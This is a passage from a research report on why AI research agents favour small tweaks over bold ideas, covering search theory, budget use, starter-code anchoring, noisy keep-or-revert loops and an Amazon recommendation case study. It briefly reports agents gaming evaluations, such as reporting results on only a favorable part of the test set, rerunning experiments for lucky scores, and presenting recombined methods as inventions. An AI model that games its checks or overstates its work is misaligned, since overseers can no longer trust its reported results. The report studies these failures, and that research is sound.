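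Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, studies the case where only the best result counts. In his example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. With interest at 10% per period, the expected net value is 55.5 for the first project alone and 19.7 for the second alone.

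Surprisingly, the company should start with the second project, the long shot. That plan is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with the first. If the long shot succeeds, the company can skip the safe project, and if it fails, it can still try the safe one. Weitzman shows that, other things being equal, the searcher should try the riskier options first.

Two of his assumptions limit how far this applies to research agents. His searcher can use only one discovery, as when two loss functions would fill the same place in the code, while an agent in a keep-or-revert loop can accumulate many small gains. His model also has no binding deadline. If the company had only one period, the two-period project would be useless, which is the same threshold as the 40 runs above.

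When rewards are equal, Weitzman's rule is to try first the option with the highest probability of success per unit of resources used, measured here in runs. A tweak has a 0.03 probability of success per run. The bold idea has a 0.1 probability but takes 40 runs, which gives 0.0025 per run, a twelfth of the tweak's. The bold idea's reward must therefore be 12 times as large to make up for its lower odds per run, which is where the 12 in the simple model comes from.

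### Learning is only useful if time remains

An agent that tries an unfamiliar method learns whether that kind of method works, and it can use the knowledge in later experiments. A failed experiment can therefore be useful, although we have treated it so far as a pure loss. The standard way to study this is a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs (the name comes from slot machines).

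Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, uses a simple version with two periods. A worker can use an old method, which succeeds with known probability *p*₁, or a new method whose success rate is unknown. At first the new method looks worse. A success would raise the worker's estimate of it to *s*, which is higher than *p*₁. The worker should try the new method if its initial expected success rate is at least

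p₁ − p₁(s − p₁) / (1 + s − p₁)

The second term is the amount of immediate success worth giving up for information. Suppose the old method works half of the time, and the new one is equally likely to work 80% of the time or not at all. The new method's expected success rate is 0.4, and *s* is 0.8 because a single success rules out the possibility that it never works. The formula gives a minimum expected success rate of 0.385, so trying the new method is barely worthwhile.

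With only one period left, trying the new method is not worthwhile, because its chance of success is 0.4 and the old method's is 0.5. Over two periods, the old method gives 1 success on average. Starting with the new method and going back to the old one if the first try fails gives 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02, where 0.8 is the new method's chance of success after a first success. Over ten periods, the same plan gives 5.98 successes against 5 for the old method, so its advantage grows from 2% to about 20%.

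The same pattern appears in more general bandit theory. When one option has a known payoff, the best strategy is to compute an index for the unknown option and choose that option while its index is higher than the known payoff. Lattimore (2015) explains in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* that the index depends only on what the learner currently believes about the option and how many rounds remain. The index equals the estimated payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks to zero as the last round approaches.

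More time raises this bonus slowly. Lattimore's bounds limit it to about 2.2 times the standard deviation of the learner's belief when 100 rounds remain, and about 2.8 times when 1,000 remain. The formula is only a rough guide for research agents, because Lattimore's learner collects a payoff in every round, while an agent is scored on its final code. The deadline has the same effect in both cases, though. An experiment in the last hour can still improve the agent's score directly, but anything else the agent learns from it goes unused.

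How far ahead an agent should plan depends on who will use what it learns. A benchmark usually ends when the total budget runs out, and nothing the agent learned about new loss functions affects its score after that. A company running the same agent could use a new method for years and in much larger models. Manso similarly argues that exploration is worth more in teams when colleagues can also use the discovery. A small change can therefore be the best choice for the agent's score even when the company paying for the experiment would gain more from exploring a new method.

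Manso also concludes that the best contract for encouraging someone to explore tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental*, Ederer and Manso tested this in a laboratory and found that people on such contracts innovated more and performed better than people on fixed wages or ordinary pay for performance. A keep-or-revert loop that tests every edit separately is more like the opposite, because it drops an idea after one bad result.

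### Are small changes the only rational choice?

A small change is sometimes the rational choice. If the agent has fewer runs than a bold idea needs, a tweak is the only sensible thing to try. The same is true if the starter code is so good that no idea could gain 12 times as much as a tweak, at least while useful tweaks remain and the scoring rule gives no bonus for risk. The strong form of the environment explanation therefore holds under these conditions, and some benchmarks may well meet them.

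A small change is not always the rational choice. A night of autoresearch is long enough to try two bold ideas with 40 runs each, so the choice depends on how large a bold idea's possible gain is relative to a tweak's. The ratio needed to justify the bold idea falls as the tweaks run out.

When the two options have similar expected payoffs, the agent also has little reason to prefer one over the other. Suppose a bold idea would gain ten times as much as a tweak, which is less than the required 12. An agent that tries one bold idea in a night of 100 runs can expect the equivalent of 2.8 successful tweaks instead of 3. That 7% loss in expected gain would hardly explain why an agent *never* tries anything bold.

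The best choice depends on the agent as well as the set-up, because *q* and *k* partly reflect the agent's skill. Si and colleagues found that 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for the mathematics task ran successfully when it coded them itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 coded them. If half as many ideas run, *q* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the required ratio rises from 12 to 24. An idea that would gain 15 times as much as a tweak is then worth trying for one agent but not for the other, even with the same code, metric and budget.

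The gap was smaller on the language model task, where 90% of Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet wrote the code and 78% when GPT-5 did, which would raise the ratio only to about 14. Part of the difference may come from Sonnet understanding its own descriptions better than GPT-5 did, and these models are now more than a year old. Whatever the exact figures, an agent that is bad at implementing new methods is right to avoid them, so its small changes are both a rational response to the set-up and a result of its own limits.

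### Do agents weigh the odds at all?

A tweak can be the best choice even if the agent didn't work out that it was. The agent might propose one out of habit, or because tuning usually follows a training script in the text it learned from. Showing that agents choose tweaks because of the budget would require evidence that their choices change with the budget.

Search agents, which answer questions by looking things up on the web, have responded little to larger budgets. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of either 30 or 100 searches per question. It made 13.8 searches on average with the smaller budget and 14.2 with the larger one. It often stopped because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck. When they displayed the remaining budget after every step, along with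 advice on how to use it, accuracy at the larger budget rose from 12.6% to 14.6%.

More recent models are also bad at estimating how much budget they need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded every step as five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on tasks such as fixing software, solving box-pushing puzzles and managing a warehouse. They then showed each model its own record up to a given step and asked how much more budget it would need to finish. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. Success at the tasks correlated only weakly with accurate estimation (about 0.35).

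Underestimating the work a project needs should make agents bolder. An agent that expects a new loss function to take 15 runs when it will take 40 would accept a ratio of 4.5 instead of 12 and start too many bold projects. This error therefore can't explain a preference for tweaks, though none of the tasks involved machine learning research.

Language models do better in simple bandit experiments. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that they explore more than people do at the beginning and less towards the end, which is at least the direction that theory recommends. But without a thinking mode, much of their exploration is random, and they seldom choose an option because they know little about it. Thinking makes them do this more often, but even thinking models hardly do it when the payoffs keep changing.

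Some developers now put the calculation into the harness. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, list six earlier research systems, four of which take no account of the remaining budget when they decide what to try next. Their own system keeps a tree of research plans and picks among them with probability proportional to

(estimated value)^α, where α = 1 / (fraction of the budget left), up to a maximum of 10

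At the start, a plan that looks twice as good as another is twice as likely to be chosen. With half of the budget left, it is four times as likely, and with a tenth left, about a thousand times as likely. So the system spreads its attempts across many plans at first and concentrates on the leading ones at the end.

This adaptive rule earned an average reward of 0.537 across six tasks, compared with 0.507 for the best of three rules with a constant α. The advantage is uncertain because the adaptive rule came first on only three tasks, and Yu and colleagues ran each task just two or three times per rule. They also measured the budget in tokens, which leaves out GPU time, and did not record whether the winning plans were bolder.

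*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes a more direct method. The harness penalizes careless hyperparameter tuning throughout the project but rewards thorough tuning only late, which leaves the early part for broader exploration. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) adjusts the credit for each improvement according to how much of the budget it used and how much remains, similar to the simple model's comparison of gains per run.

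Agents can settle on an idea early even when they have plenty of time. In the pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents explored too little before committing to an approach. The researchers then barred them from writing their papers during the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still committed too quickly to unpromising approaches, at a stage when, according to the theory, exploration is worth the most.

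## How does the starter code steer the agent?

Starter code may favor small changes in three ways. First, it makes local edits easy, since the agent can alter one line of a program that already runs, while a different method might mean rewriting half the program and debugging the result. Second, it may lead the agent to think only of improvements to the supplied method. Third, the more room for improvement the starter code leaves, the more small changes can gain.

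Ease of editing and headroom both fit into the simple model, in which a bold idea is the better choice if *G*/*g* is larger than *pk*/*q*. Ease of editing affects *k*, the number of runs a bold idea needs. Headroom affects *p*, the chance that a tweak succeeds, and *g*, the gain if it does. The formula doesn't include anchoring, because an agent can't weigh an idea it never thinks of. It is also hard to attribute anchoring to either the set-up or the AI model, since the starter code triggers it but a better researcher might resist it.

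Starter code reduces the work of testing bold ideas too. An agent that wants to test a new loss function doesn't have to write a data loader, a training loop and an evaluation script first. Zou and colleagues built FML-bench on existing research repositories partly so that agents could concentrate on algorithms instead of engineering. Starter code therefore favors tweaks only if it saves more work on them than on bold ideas.

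### Weak starter code rewards standard fixes

In one AutoLab task, the starter code leaves a lot of room for improvement. The agent has 12 hours on one GPU to train a language model from scratch, and the supplied model is tiny, with a perplexity of about 95. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The human-written reference solution reaches about 23. According to Xu and colleagues, the way to close the gap is to choose a better model size, replace old components with current ones and use a sensible learning-rate schedule. An experienced engineer would know all of these fixes, and nearly all of them are tweaks.

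With *p* = 0.03, *k* = 40 and *q* = 0.1, a bold idea had to gain 12 times as much as a tweak. If half of the obvious fixes work because the starter code is so outdated, that multiple rises to *pk*/*q* = 0.5 × 40 / 0.1 = 200. If ten fixes share the 72-point improvement equally, each gains about 7 points. A bold idea would then have to lower perplexity by more than 1,400 points, which is impossible because perplexity starts at 95. No bold idea could be worth trying before the standard fixes, so the strong form of the environment explanation holds at the start of a task like this.

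After the fixes, bold ideas become more attractive again, but the scoring may not reward them. On some AutoLab tasks, the score rises linearly and reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent matches the reference solution, so a new method that beat the reference would score no higher. The speed tasks use a logarithmic scale, on which the reference gets 0.5 and faster code gets more. One of them starts with an attention calculation that takes 750 milliseconds. The reference solution takes 100 milliseconds, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 after 44 rounds of measuring and editing, for a score of about 0.93.

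Other AutoLab tasks steer the agent towards known techniques even more directly. The supplied configuration for fine-tuning an image generator runs out of GPU memory, so the agent has to fix that before it can try anything else. Another task asks for a network that sorts 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The starter code uses 80 comparisons and the reference uses 60, the fewest known. An agent can match the reference by reproducing a published design, but beating it would take a mathematical discovery.

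Li and colleagues looked for novelty only in solutions from AutoLab. We can therefore learn a lot from their count about how agents improve weak code, but not much about what the same agents would do if the starting code were already good.

### How much of the gain comes from tuning?

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) started agents from much stronger code. They collected 20 published benchmarks in which machine learning models do scientific work, such as forecasting how much carbon forests will store or calculating how power flows through an electricity grid. For each benchmark, they reproduced the best published model, and the agent had 12 hours on eight H200 GPUs to improve it. They cleaned up the code and hid the test data. In a pilot with the original repositories, the agent had gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results for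 only a favorable part of the test set.

Ten of the 20 starting models were already tuned. Seven had been through a hyperparameter search in their source papers, and the other three had been tuned there on validation data or by a similar method. Even so, on every benchmark, at least one of the four agents beat the starting model. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the metric by 10.4% on average, and GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness improved it by 4.4%.

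On six benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues also gave Opus 4.6 the same time and hardware but limited it to searching over the hyperparameters in the starter code's configuration, using random search or TPE. It could not change the loss, the architecture or any other part of the structure. The table compares this restricted condition with the average of four unrestricted runs.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Had its authors tuned it? | Unrestricted gain | Gain from tuning only | Share recovered |
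|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Classifies changing objects in the sky | Yes, on validation data | 0.5% | 0.2% | about 40% |
| DART-Eval | Predicts the activity of stretches of DNA | No | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
| TIDMAD | Removes noise from a dark-matter detector's signal | No | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| CheMixHub | Predicts the properties of chemical mixtures | Yes, by search | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Mars-Bench | Finds landforms in images of Mars | Yes, by search | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
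| PFDelta | Calculates power flow in a grid | Yes, by search | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |
| Mean | | | 19.9% | 2.8% | 14% |

Tuning alone recovered 14% of the average gain. Mars-Bench and PFDelta dominate that figure because their gains were so large, and averaging the six individual shares gives 27%. Either way, most of the improvement came from changes that a hyperparameter search could not make. The agent could use TPE, one of the best methods that Ferreira and colleagues tested, so a weak tuner is less likely to have exaggerated the difference here than in the autoresearch comparison.

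The agent does more than tune settings, but that doesn't mean it invents new methods. On Mars-Bench, much of the gain came from replacing one standard object detector, RetinaNet, with another, older one, Faster R-CNN. The swap counts as a tweak, even though it nearly doubled the detection score, from 16.5 to 30.4.

The best example of an algorithmic change comes from PFDelta, which measures how far a model's predictions violate the balance of power in the grid. Opus added a version of that measure to the training loss. Zhong and colleagues report that the agent found a reformulation of this kind in only two of its four runs. Those two runs gained about 65%, and the other two about 31%, which was still far more than tuning achieved.

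Tuning recovered nearly half of the gain on the two benchmarks whose authors had not tuned their models, and only about a tenth on the three whose authors had run a search. The earlier searches may have left less room for tuning to help, but the absolute gain from tuning was no smaller on those three benchmarks. Its share was low there because the other changes gained so much. Six benchmarks with different metrics are too few to show whether earlier tuning explains the difference.

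Opus still tuned hyperparameters more often than it made any other kind of change. It did so in 56% of its tasks and changed the architecture in 44%. Counting an agent's edits can therefore make it look as if it mainly tunes hyperparameters, even when other edits produce most of the improvement.

### Do agents stick to the method they are shown?

The standard instructions in this study told the agent to begin by exploring the paper, the repository and the reproduced model, which is likely to anchor the agent to the existing approach. Zhong and colleagues noticed that agents often found an improvement within the first hour and then spent the rest of the run adjusting settings around it.

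They wrote three additional sets of instructions, called skills, to counter such habits. In the research skill, four helper agents review the scientific and machine learning literature, and the main agent must wait for them to finish before exploring the code. It must then look for the strongest available methods "instead of anchoring on the provided baseline". The second skill forbids tuning the baseline in the first round of experiments and explains how to keep the GPUs busy. The third interrupts the agent every hour and has it check whether it is only adjusting hyperparameters.

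With all three skills, Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and it did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. On forest carbon, for example, Opus without the skills trained 14 copies of the supplied type of model and combined their predictions, which took about 49 GPU hours and reduced the error by 14.7%. With the skills, it replaced the supplied model with a different type of transformer. Eight copies took less than 6 GPU hours to train and reduced the error by 35.3%.

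Opus was evidently capable of the better architecture but did not adopt it in the ordinary run, which fits anchoring well. However, Zhong and colleagues tested the skills only as a package, so the extra gain could also come from better use of the GPUs or from the instruction to be bold. They also designed the skills after studying the agents' failures on the same benchmarks, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

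*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test, with 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent may change only one component of a system, such as the loss function or one block of a neural network. The editable part is just large enough to implement every strong method that people have already devised for the problem. Lyu and colleagues checked this by implementing those methods within it and reproducing their published results.

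Lyu and colleagues also blocked the usual ways to gain from tweaks. The agent can't train for longer or change the batch size outside a protected range, and the evaluator rejects models with too many parameters. The agent can still adjust hyperparameters that are part of the method, such as the learning-rate schedule in a task about optimizers. At the start, it sees the full code of at least three human methods, including the strongest they could reproduce. It may then take up to 20 actions and run up to three tests.

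For each measurement, the worst human method gets 0 and the best gets 50. Different human methods win in different settings, so the best single method for each task averages 42.6 rather than 50. The best agent, Opus 4.6, scored 36.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 34.9. Opus beat the human methods in robotics (45.6 against 41.7) and in optimization and theory (50.1 against 41.3). These models are no longer the strongest available, so current agents may do better.

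An agent that resubmitted the best human method for every task would have scored 42.6, more than any of the agents did. The smallest possible change would therefore have been the best choice on average, but the agents tried to write a new algorithm, as instructed. Instructions can evidently lead agents to make larger changes than would score best.

The new algorithms were mostly not very new. Experts who reviewed the submissions found that agents usually recombined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the result as an invention. Truly new components were rare, and the agents seldom gave a reason why they should help. Lyu and colleagues also measured how closely each submission resembled each human method, based on shared words and three-word sequences in the code. They then computed

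q = Σ sᵢβᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where *sᵢ* is the submission's similarity to human method *i* and *βᵢ* is that method's score. Suppose the three human methods score 0, 30 and 50, and a submission's similarities to them are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Then *q* is 41, because the submission mostly resembles the best one. Across all submissions, a higher *q* went with a higher score. The relationship was statistically significant for the three weakest models individually, but not for Opus or Gemini.

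This could mean that weaker models succeed by imitating good examples, but sensible solutions to the same problem can also look similar. Every agent saw the examples, so there is no way to tell what the agents would have written without them.

When Lyu and colleagues let agents edit more of the code, the agents often changed things unrelated to the task and performed worse. Restricting agents to one component therefore doesn't seem to be what held them back, which supports the model explanation. The support is limited, though, because the human examples were still there and an agent with three tests has little chance to develop an unfamiliar idea.

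### Does moving further from the starter code help?

If starter code holds agents back, those that move further away from it might get better results. The May 2026 version of FML-bench includes a way to check. After each successful experiment, Zou and colleagues passed the agent's entire codebase through GraphCodeBERT, a model that converts a program into a list of numbers (an embedding). Programs with similar structure get similar embeddings. They then calculated

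reach = max ‖eₜ − e_base‖

spread = (1/n) Σ ‖eₜ − ē‖

Here *eₜ* is the embedding at step *t*, *e_base* is the embedding of the starter code, *ē* is the average of the agent's *n* embeddings, and the double bars mean distance. Reach is the furthest the agent got from the starter code, and spread is how scattered its attempts were. They also grouped similar attempts into families and counted the families. The table gives the averages for the six agents.

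| Agent | Reach | Spread | Families per 100 valid attempts | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 139.6 | 28.4 | 4.7 | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | 110.6 | 23.4 | 3.4 | 0.192 |
| AIDE | 73.0 | 16.2 | 3.6 | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | 42.4 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 122.6 | 23.7 | 6.3 | 0.132 |
| AIRA | 71.2 | 14.6 | 4.1 | 0.132 |

Distance from the starter code was only weakly linked to improvement. Over 324 runs, the rank correlation between reach and improvement was 0.115, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.094 for spread, which is not statistically significant, and 0.012 for the number of families. OpenEvolve, which evolves a population of programs, tried the most families but stayed closest to the starter code and came fourth. Agents did slightly better when their attempts varied along a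 few consistent directions rather than many.

Even the link with reach may be a coincidence, because Zou and colleagues tested twelve measures and reach only narrowly passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.039). Reach is also a poor measure of boldness, because accepted tweaks can add up to a large reach, while a new loss function might barely move the embedding.

The October 2025 version of FML-bench, which tested three agents on eight tasks, reached a different conclusion about breadth. Zou and colleagues found that agents exploring many ideas did better than one that kept refining a single line of work. More diverse attempts were associated with better results on five of the eight tasks, although the researchers counted p-values of up to 0.15 as suggestive evidence.

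The later result is more reliable because the earlier comparison was uneven. Each agent was supposed to take 100 steps, but Claude Code, the narrow explorer, usually stopped early and completed only 7% of them. The AI Scientist, the broad explorer, completed them all, and may have won because it ran more experiments. The agents also used different language models and code editors. The 2026 version gave every agent the same model, editor and number of steps, and broad exploration no longer had a general advantage. The results for AdaptiveSearch suggest that it may still help when an agent gets stuck.

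The older version contains some evidence that starter code needn't confine agents to tuning. Zou and colleagues classified the changes in the agents' best and worst attempts. GPT-5's best attempts all relied on algorithmic changes, as did 69% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst attempts. Every agent started from a working repository, but the tasks called for new or improved methods. The sample is small, and the categories may not exactly match this report's definition of an algorithmic change.

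### Did The AI Scientist become bolder without templates?

Comparing the two versions of The AI Scientist looks like a natural test of what starter code does. The first version, from 2024, was built to automate research from the initial idea to the written paper, and it relied on code templates that people had prepared by hand. The second version, from 2025, relied on them less, which Zou and colleagues say made it more general. If templates kept the first version's ideas small, the second version should have produced larger ones.

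But its developers also changed how the system searches. The first version generates a batch of ideas at the start and pursues each one separately, so it can't apply what it learns from one idea to another. The second uses its tree search and a journal of results instead. If the second version's ideas were larger, either change could be responsible.

In the 2026 FML-bench tests, Zou and colleagues gave both versions of the agent the same starter code and language model. The second version still moved 14% further from the starter code and improved the results by more. The template can't explain that difference, so it remains unclear whether removing the templates made the ideas any larger.

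### The missing comparison

None of these studies runs the direct test, which would give the same agent the same task with and without starter code. MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench leave out starter code, but their tasks also differ from those in autoresearch or AutoLab in many other ways. Zhong and colleagues suggest extending their work by running the same benchmarks without a baseline and comparing the results.

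Removing all the code would take away the easy edits, the example to imitate and the head start together, so it would not separate the three effects. To isolate anchoring, experimenters could show the code to one group of agents immediately and have another group write down its ideas before seeing it. To study headroom, they could supply a weak and a strong version of the same program. To keep the engineering easy without suggesting a method, they could provide the data loader and the evaluation script but no model.

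The experimenters would also need to record what agents try in the first few hours, before the agents have working code of their own to tweak.

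## What does a single metric reward and discard?

In a keep-or-revert loop, an agent keeps a change only if it improves a single score, whatever code the agent started from. Computer scientists call this greedy hill climbing. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a much higher one stands across a small valley. Similarly, an agent in this loop discards a change that worsens the score at first, even if further work would then improve it.

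### A good idea that fails twice

Suppose the starting script scores 0.991 bits per byte, and the agent tries adding a second term to the loss. The new loss works well, but only with a lower learning rate. The scores below are invented.

| Run | Loss | Learning rate | Score (lower is better) | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | 0.991 | Records the baseline |
| 2 | New | Old | 0.996 | Restores the old loss |
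| 3 | Old | Lower | 0.993 | Restores the old learning rate |
| Never happens | New | Lower | 0.984 | Would keep both edits |

The two edits would gain 0.007 together, but each looks like a mistake by itself. The loop restores the old loss after run 2, so the agent tests the lower learning rate in run 3 without the new loss.

The loop undoes the code change but keeps the log, so a careful agent could still come back to the idea. It could also make both edits before starting a run, but then it would have to guess the right combination. If the new loss depends on three settings, and each might need to go up, go down or stay the same, one run tests only one of 27 combinations.

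*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* suggests some ways around this, though they are untested and based on a single run. A harness could keep a few rival versions of the code and divide the experiments among them, which would give the new loss time to improve before it had to beat the old one. It could also require every tenth experiment, say, to use a mechanism the agent has never tried, even if the agent expects it to fail. The agent in that case study became more cautious after failures, and a quota would counteract that.

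It isn't clear how much greedy search hurts results in practice. In the FML-bench tests, Zou and colleagues found that tree search did no better on average than autoresearch, and that early convergence correlated with better final scores. Valleys like the one in the table may be rare on those tasks, or agents may seldom have ideas good enough to justify crossing one.

### Lucky scores

Training is noisy, so the same script gets a slightly different score each time it runs. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and scores each one once. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. With a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte, that is an apparent gain of about 0.0025 bits per byte.

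The loop would also keep several of these useless changes. If the baseline is the first score, the second has a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of changes kept is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

So the agent would keep about four useless edits overnight, and its log would appear to show steady progress. Over 700 changes, the expected number of useless edits kept rises only to about six. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 of 700, so luck alone probably doesn't explain that run.

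Usually some changes do have an effect, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the real share as

s² / (s² + e²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes' true effects and *e* is the standard deviation of the noise. If the true effects vary half as much as the noise, only a fifth of the winner's lead over the average change is real.

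Noise makes tweaking look more productive than it is. In the simple model, where 3% of tweaks succeed and each success gains 0.001, an agent that makes 40 tweaks can expect a real gain of 0.0012. But if none of the 40 changes had any effect, the best would still score about 0.0022 better than average by luck, which is more than the real gain. A bold idea that gained 0.012 would stand out from the noise, but an agent that spends 40 runs on one idea has fewer chances of a lucky score than an agent that tries 40 tweaks. Some agents rerun nearly identical experiments until they get a lucky score.

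Hu and Tang measured the effect in a different kind of loop, where language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions for a task, such as sorting questions by topic. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a small set of test items. The researchers also scored the results on 600 items that the loop never used. With 16 test items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than on the unused ones. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

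The problem persisted when a newer model started from competent instructions. With 16 test items, its reported accuracy rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while its accuracy on the unused items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

### What it costs to correct for luck

Experimenters can reduce the effect of luck by repeating runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data. Averaging *r* runs divides the noise by √*r*. If an agent has 100 runs and tests every change four times, the best of its 25 changes will look only about one standard deviation better than average by luck, but the agent tests a quarter as many changes as it could by running each one once.

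Repeating only the promising runs takes less compute. An agent could test 80 changes once, run the best five four more times each, and choose between them using only the new scores. That also takes 100 runs, and the part of the winner's score due to luck falls to about 0.6 standard deviations. A real gain the size of the noise is still hard to confirm. For that gain to be twice as large as the uncertainty in the comparison, the agent needs eight runs each of the old and new scripts, which take 80 minutes in autoresearch.

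Repeated seeds don't help if the agent has gradually fitted its code to the validation text. Detecting that requires a held-out score, measured on data that the loop never uses to choose between changes. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh items used a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still wrong by about 6 points, which is as large as a typical gain.

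*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) applies the same idea to spacecraft control. The paper describes an agent that searches quickly using single noisy scores, followed by a separate audit to determine which results to believe.

Stricter rules for keeping changes didn't help in Hu and Tang's tests. They tried a rule that chose a winner on half of the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points behind the greedy rule on average, a difference within the margin of error. A standard significance test did much worse on the question-sorting task, where it gave up 7 to 12 points of real improvement. Stricter rules may have failed to help because later changes have to beat a lucky score, which partly corrects the error. These loops edited instructions rather than training code, so the result may not carry over to autoresearch. But it suggests that greedy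 acceptance isn't necessarily a bad way to search, even when it badly exaggerates progress.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), Chandran, Kim and colleagues describe using the autoresearch method to improve Amazon's book recommendations. They ran more than 220 experiments on two systems over twelve weeks.

One system assigns each book a sequence of codes. Books that share the first code belong to the same broad cluster, and books that share more codes belong to the same finer cluster. The agent had to maximize

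weighted coherence = 0.5 L1 + 0.3 L2 + 0.2 L3

where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities between books in the same cluster at the first three levels. The agent discovered that it could raise this number by making more codes available, because smaller clusters contain more similar books. Many of the deeper clusters ended up with a single book, which made them useless for browsing. This is milder than the evaluation shortcuts in AutoLab, since the agent really did improve what the researchers had asked it to improve.

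Chandran and colleagues then limited the number of levels and added measures of genre purity and cluster size. In 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three targets at once, and it never questioned whether the targets were compatible or whether coherence was the right thing to measure. The researchers call this "metric fixation" and consider it an unsolved problem.

The agent did not criticize the metric, but this is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. The agent could change the training settings but not the evaluation, as Chandran and colleagues acknowledge, so it had nothing to gain from such criticism. A human contractor paid according to the coherence score might not have criticized it either.

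*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes a related problem with averages. Suppose a change improves recommendations by 2 points for the 90% of customers who buy popular books and worsens them by 10 points for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8 points, so the loop keeps the change.

### Did the extra agents cause the gains?

Amazon's other system represents each book as a list of numbers, so that books the same customers tend to buy are close together. Its metric, Recall@6, measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Engineers had spent four weeks tuning a baseline to 3.79%. Each experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs.

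The main agent, the Researcher, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and wrote the training code. Chandran and colleagues later added two helpers that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The Code Fixer repaired each script before it ran. The Criticizer wrote a few sentences suggesting a different direction, but only when the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments.

| Agents | What the Researcher could change | Best Recall@6 | Compared with the baseline |
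|---|---|---|---|
| None (engineers' baseline) | | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| Researcher | Hyperparameters and architecture | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| Researcher | All of the training code | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | All of the training code | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer | All of the training code | 6.90% | 1.82× |

The last figure comes from the best of 11 evaluation dates. The average over those dates was 6.18%, or 1.63 times the baseline, which is still a large improvement.

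Chandran and colleagues argue that the added agents caused the gains. They report that the Code Fixer corrected 14 bugs the first time they used it, including one that would have left most of the GPUs idle for more than ten hours. They also credit the Criticizer with breaking a plateau. Recall@6 had stalled at 5.48% while the Researcher tried different combinations of compressed features, and the Criticizer attributed this to "an input representation problem". The Researcher then built features from chains of books that customers had bought together, and Recall@6 rose to 5.98% in three experiments. They say that the Researcher working alone stayed stuck however many experiments it ran.

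The case for the bug fixes is convincing, because a script that uses one of eight GPUs can't get a fair test. The case for the Criticizer is weaker. Its message came just before a jump, but the jump accounts for only 0.50 of the 1.42 points between the last two rows. The rest came from later experiments that built on the new features, and the Researcher might eventually have found a similar direction without the Criticizer.

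A more serious problem is that Chandran and colleagues added the agents one after another, and each new run inherited the findings of earlier ones, so the full team also had the most accumulated knowledge. They admit they cannot rule this out as a cause. The helpers also used Opus, a stronger model than the Researcher's, so some of the gain may come from the model rather than from having a critic. A fair test would start several runs from the same code and notes, add the Criticizer to a random half, and give the other half an Opus Researcher with no critic.

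Even so, the agents had to raise the same single metric in every row, yet they went from failing to beat the baseline to changing the loss and the inputs. A single metric therefore doesn't confine an agent to tweaks, at least when experiments are long and something prompts the agent to change direction.

The Researcher once made an improvement outside its metric. The baseline covered only about 17% of the books because the rest had no record of being bought together with other books. The Researcher noticed this gap during an unrelated experiment on the loss function and designed a way to place the missing books using only their text, which raised coverage 5.8-fold. No one had asked it to do this, although it could see statistics about the data. The change did not improve Recall@6, so a strict keep-or-revert loop would have undone it.

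### Rewarding novelty as well as quality

If a single quality score keeps agents from original ideas, a search that also rewards originality should produce more of them. *Heuresis* (2026) tested this with 3,222 scored runs on pretraining language models, reinforcement learning and making models forget selected information.

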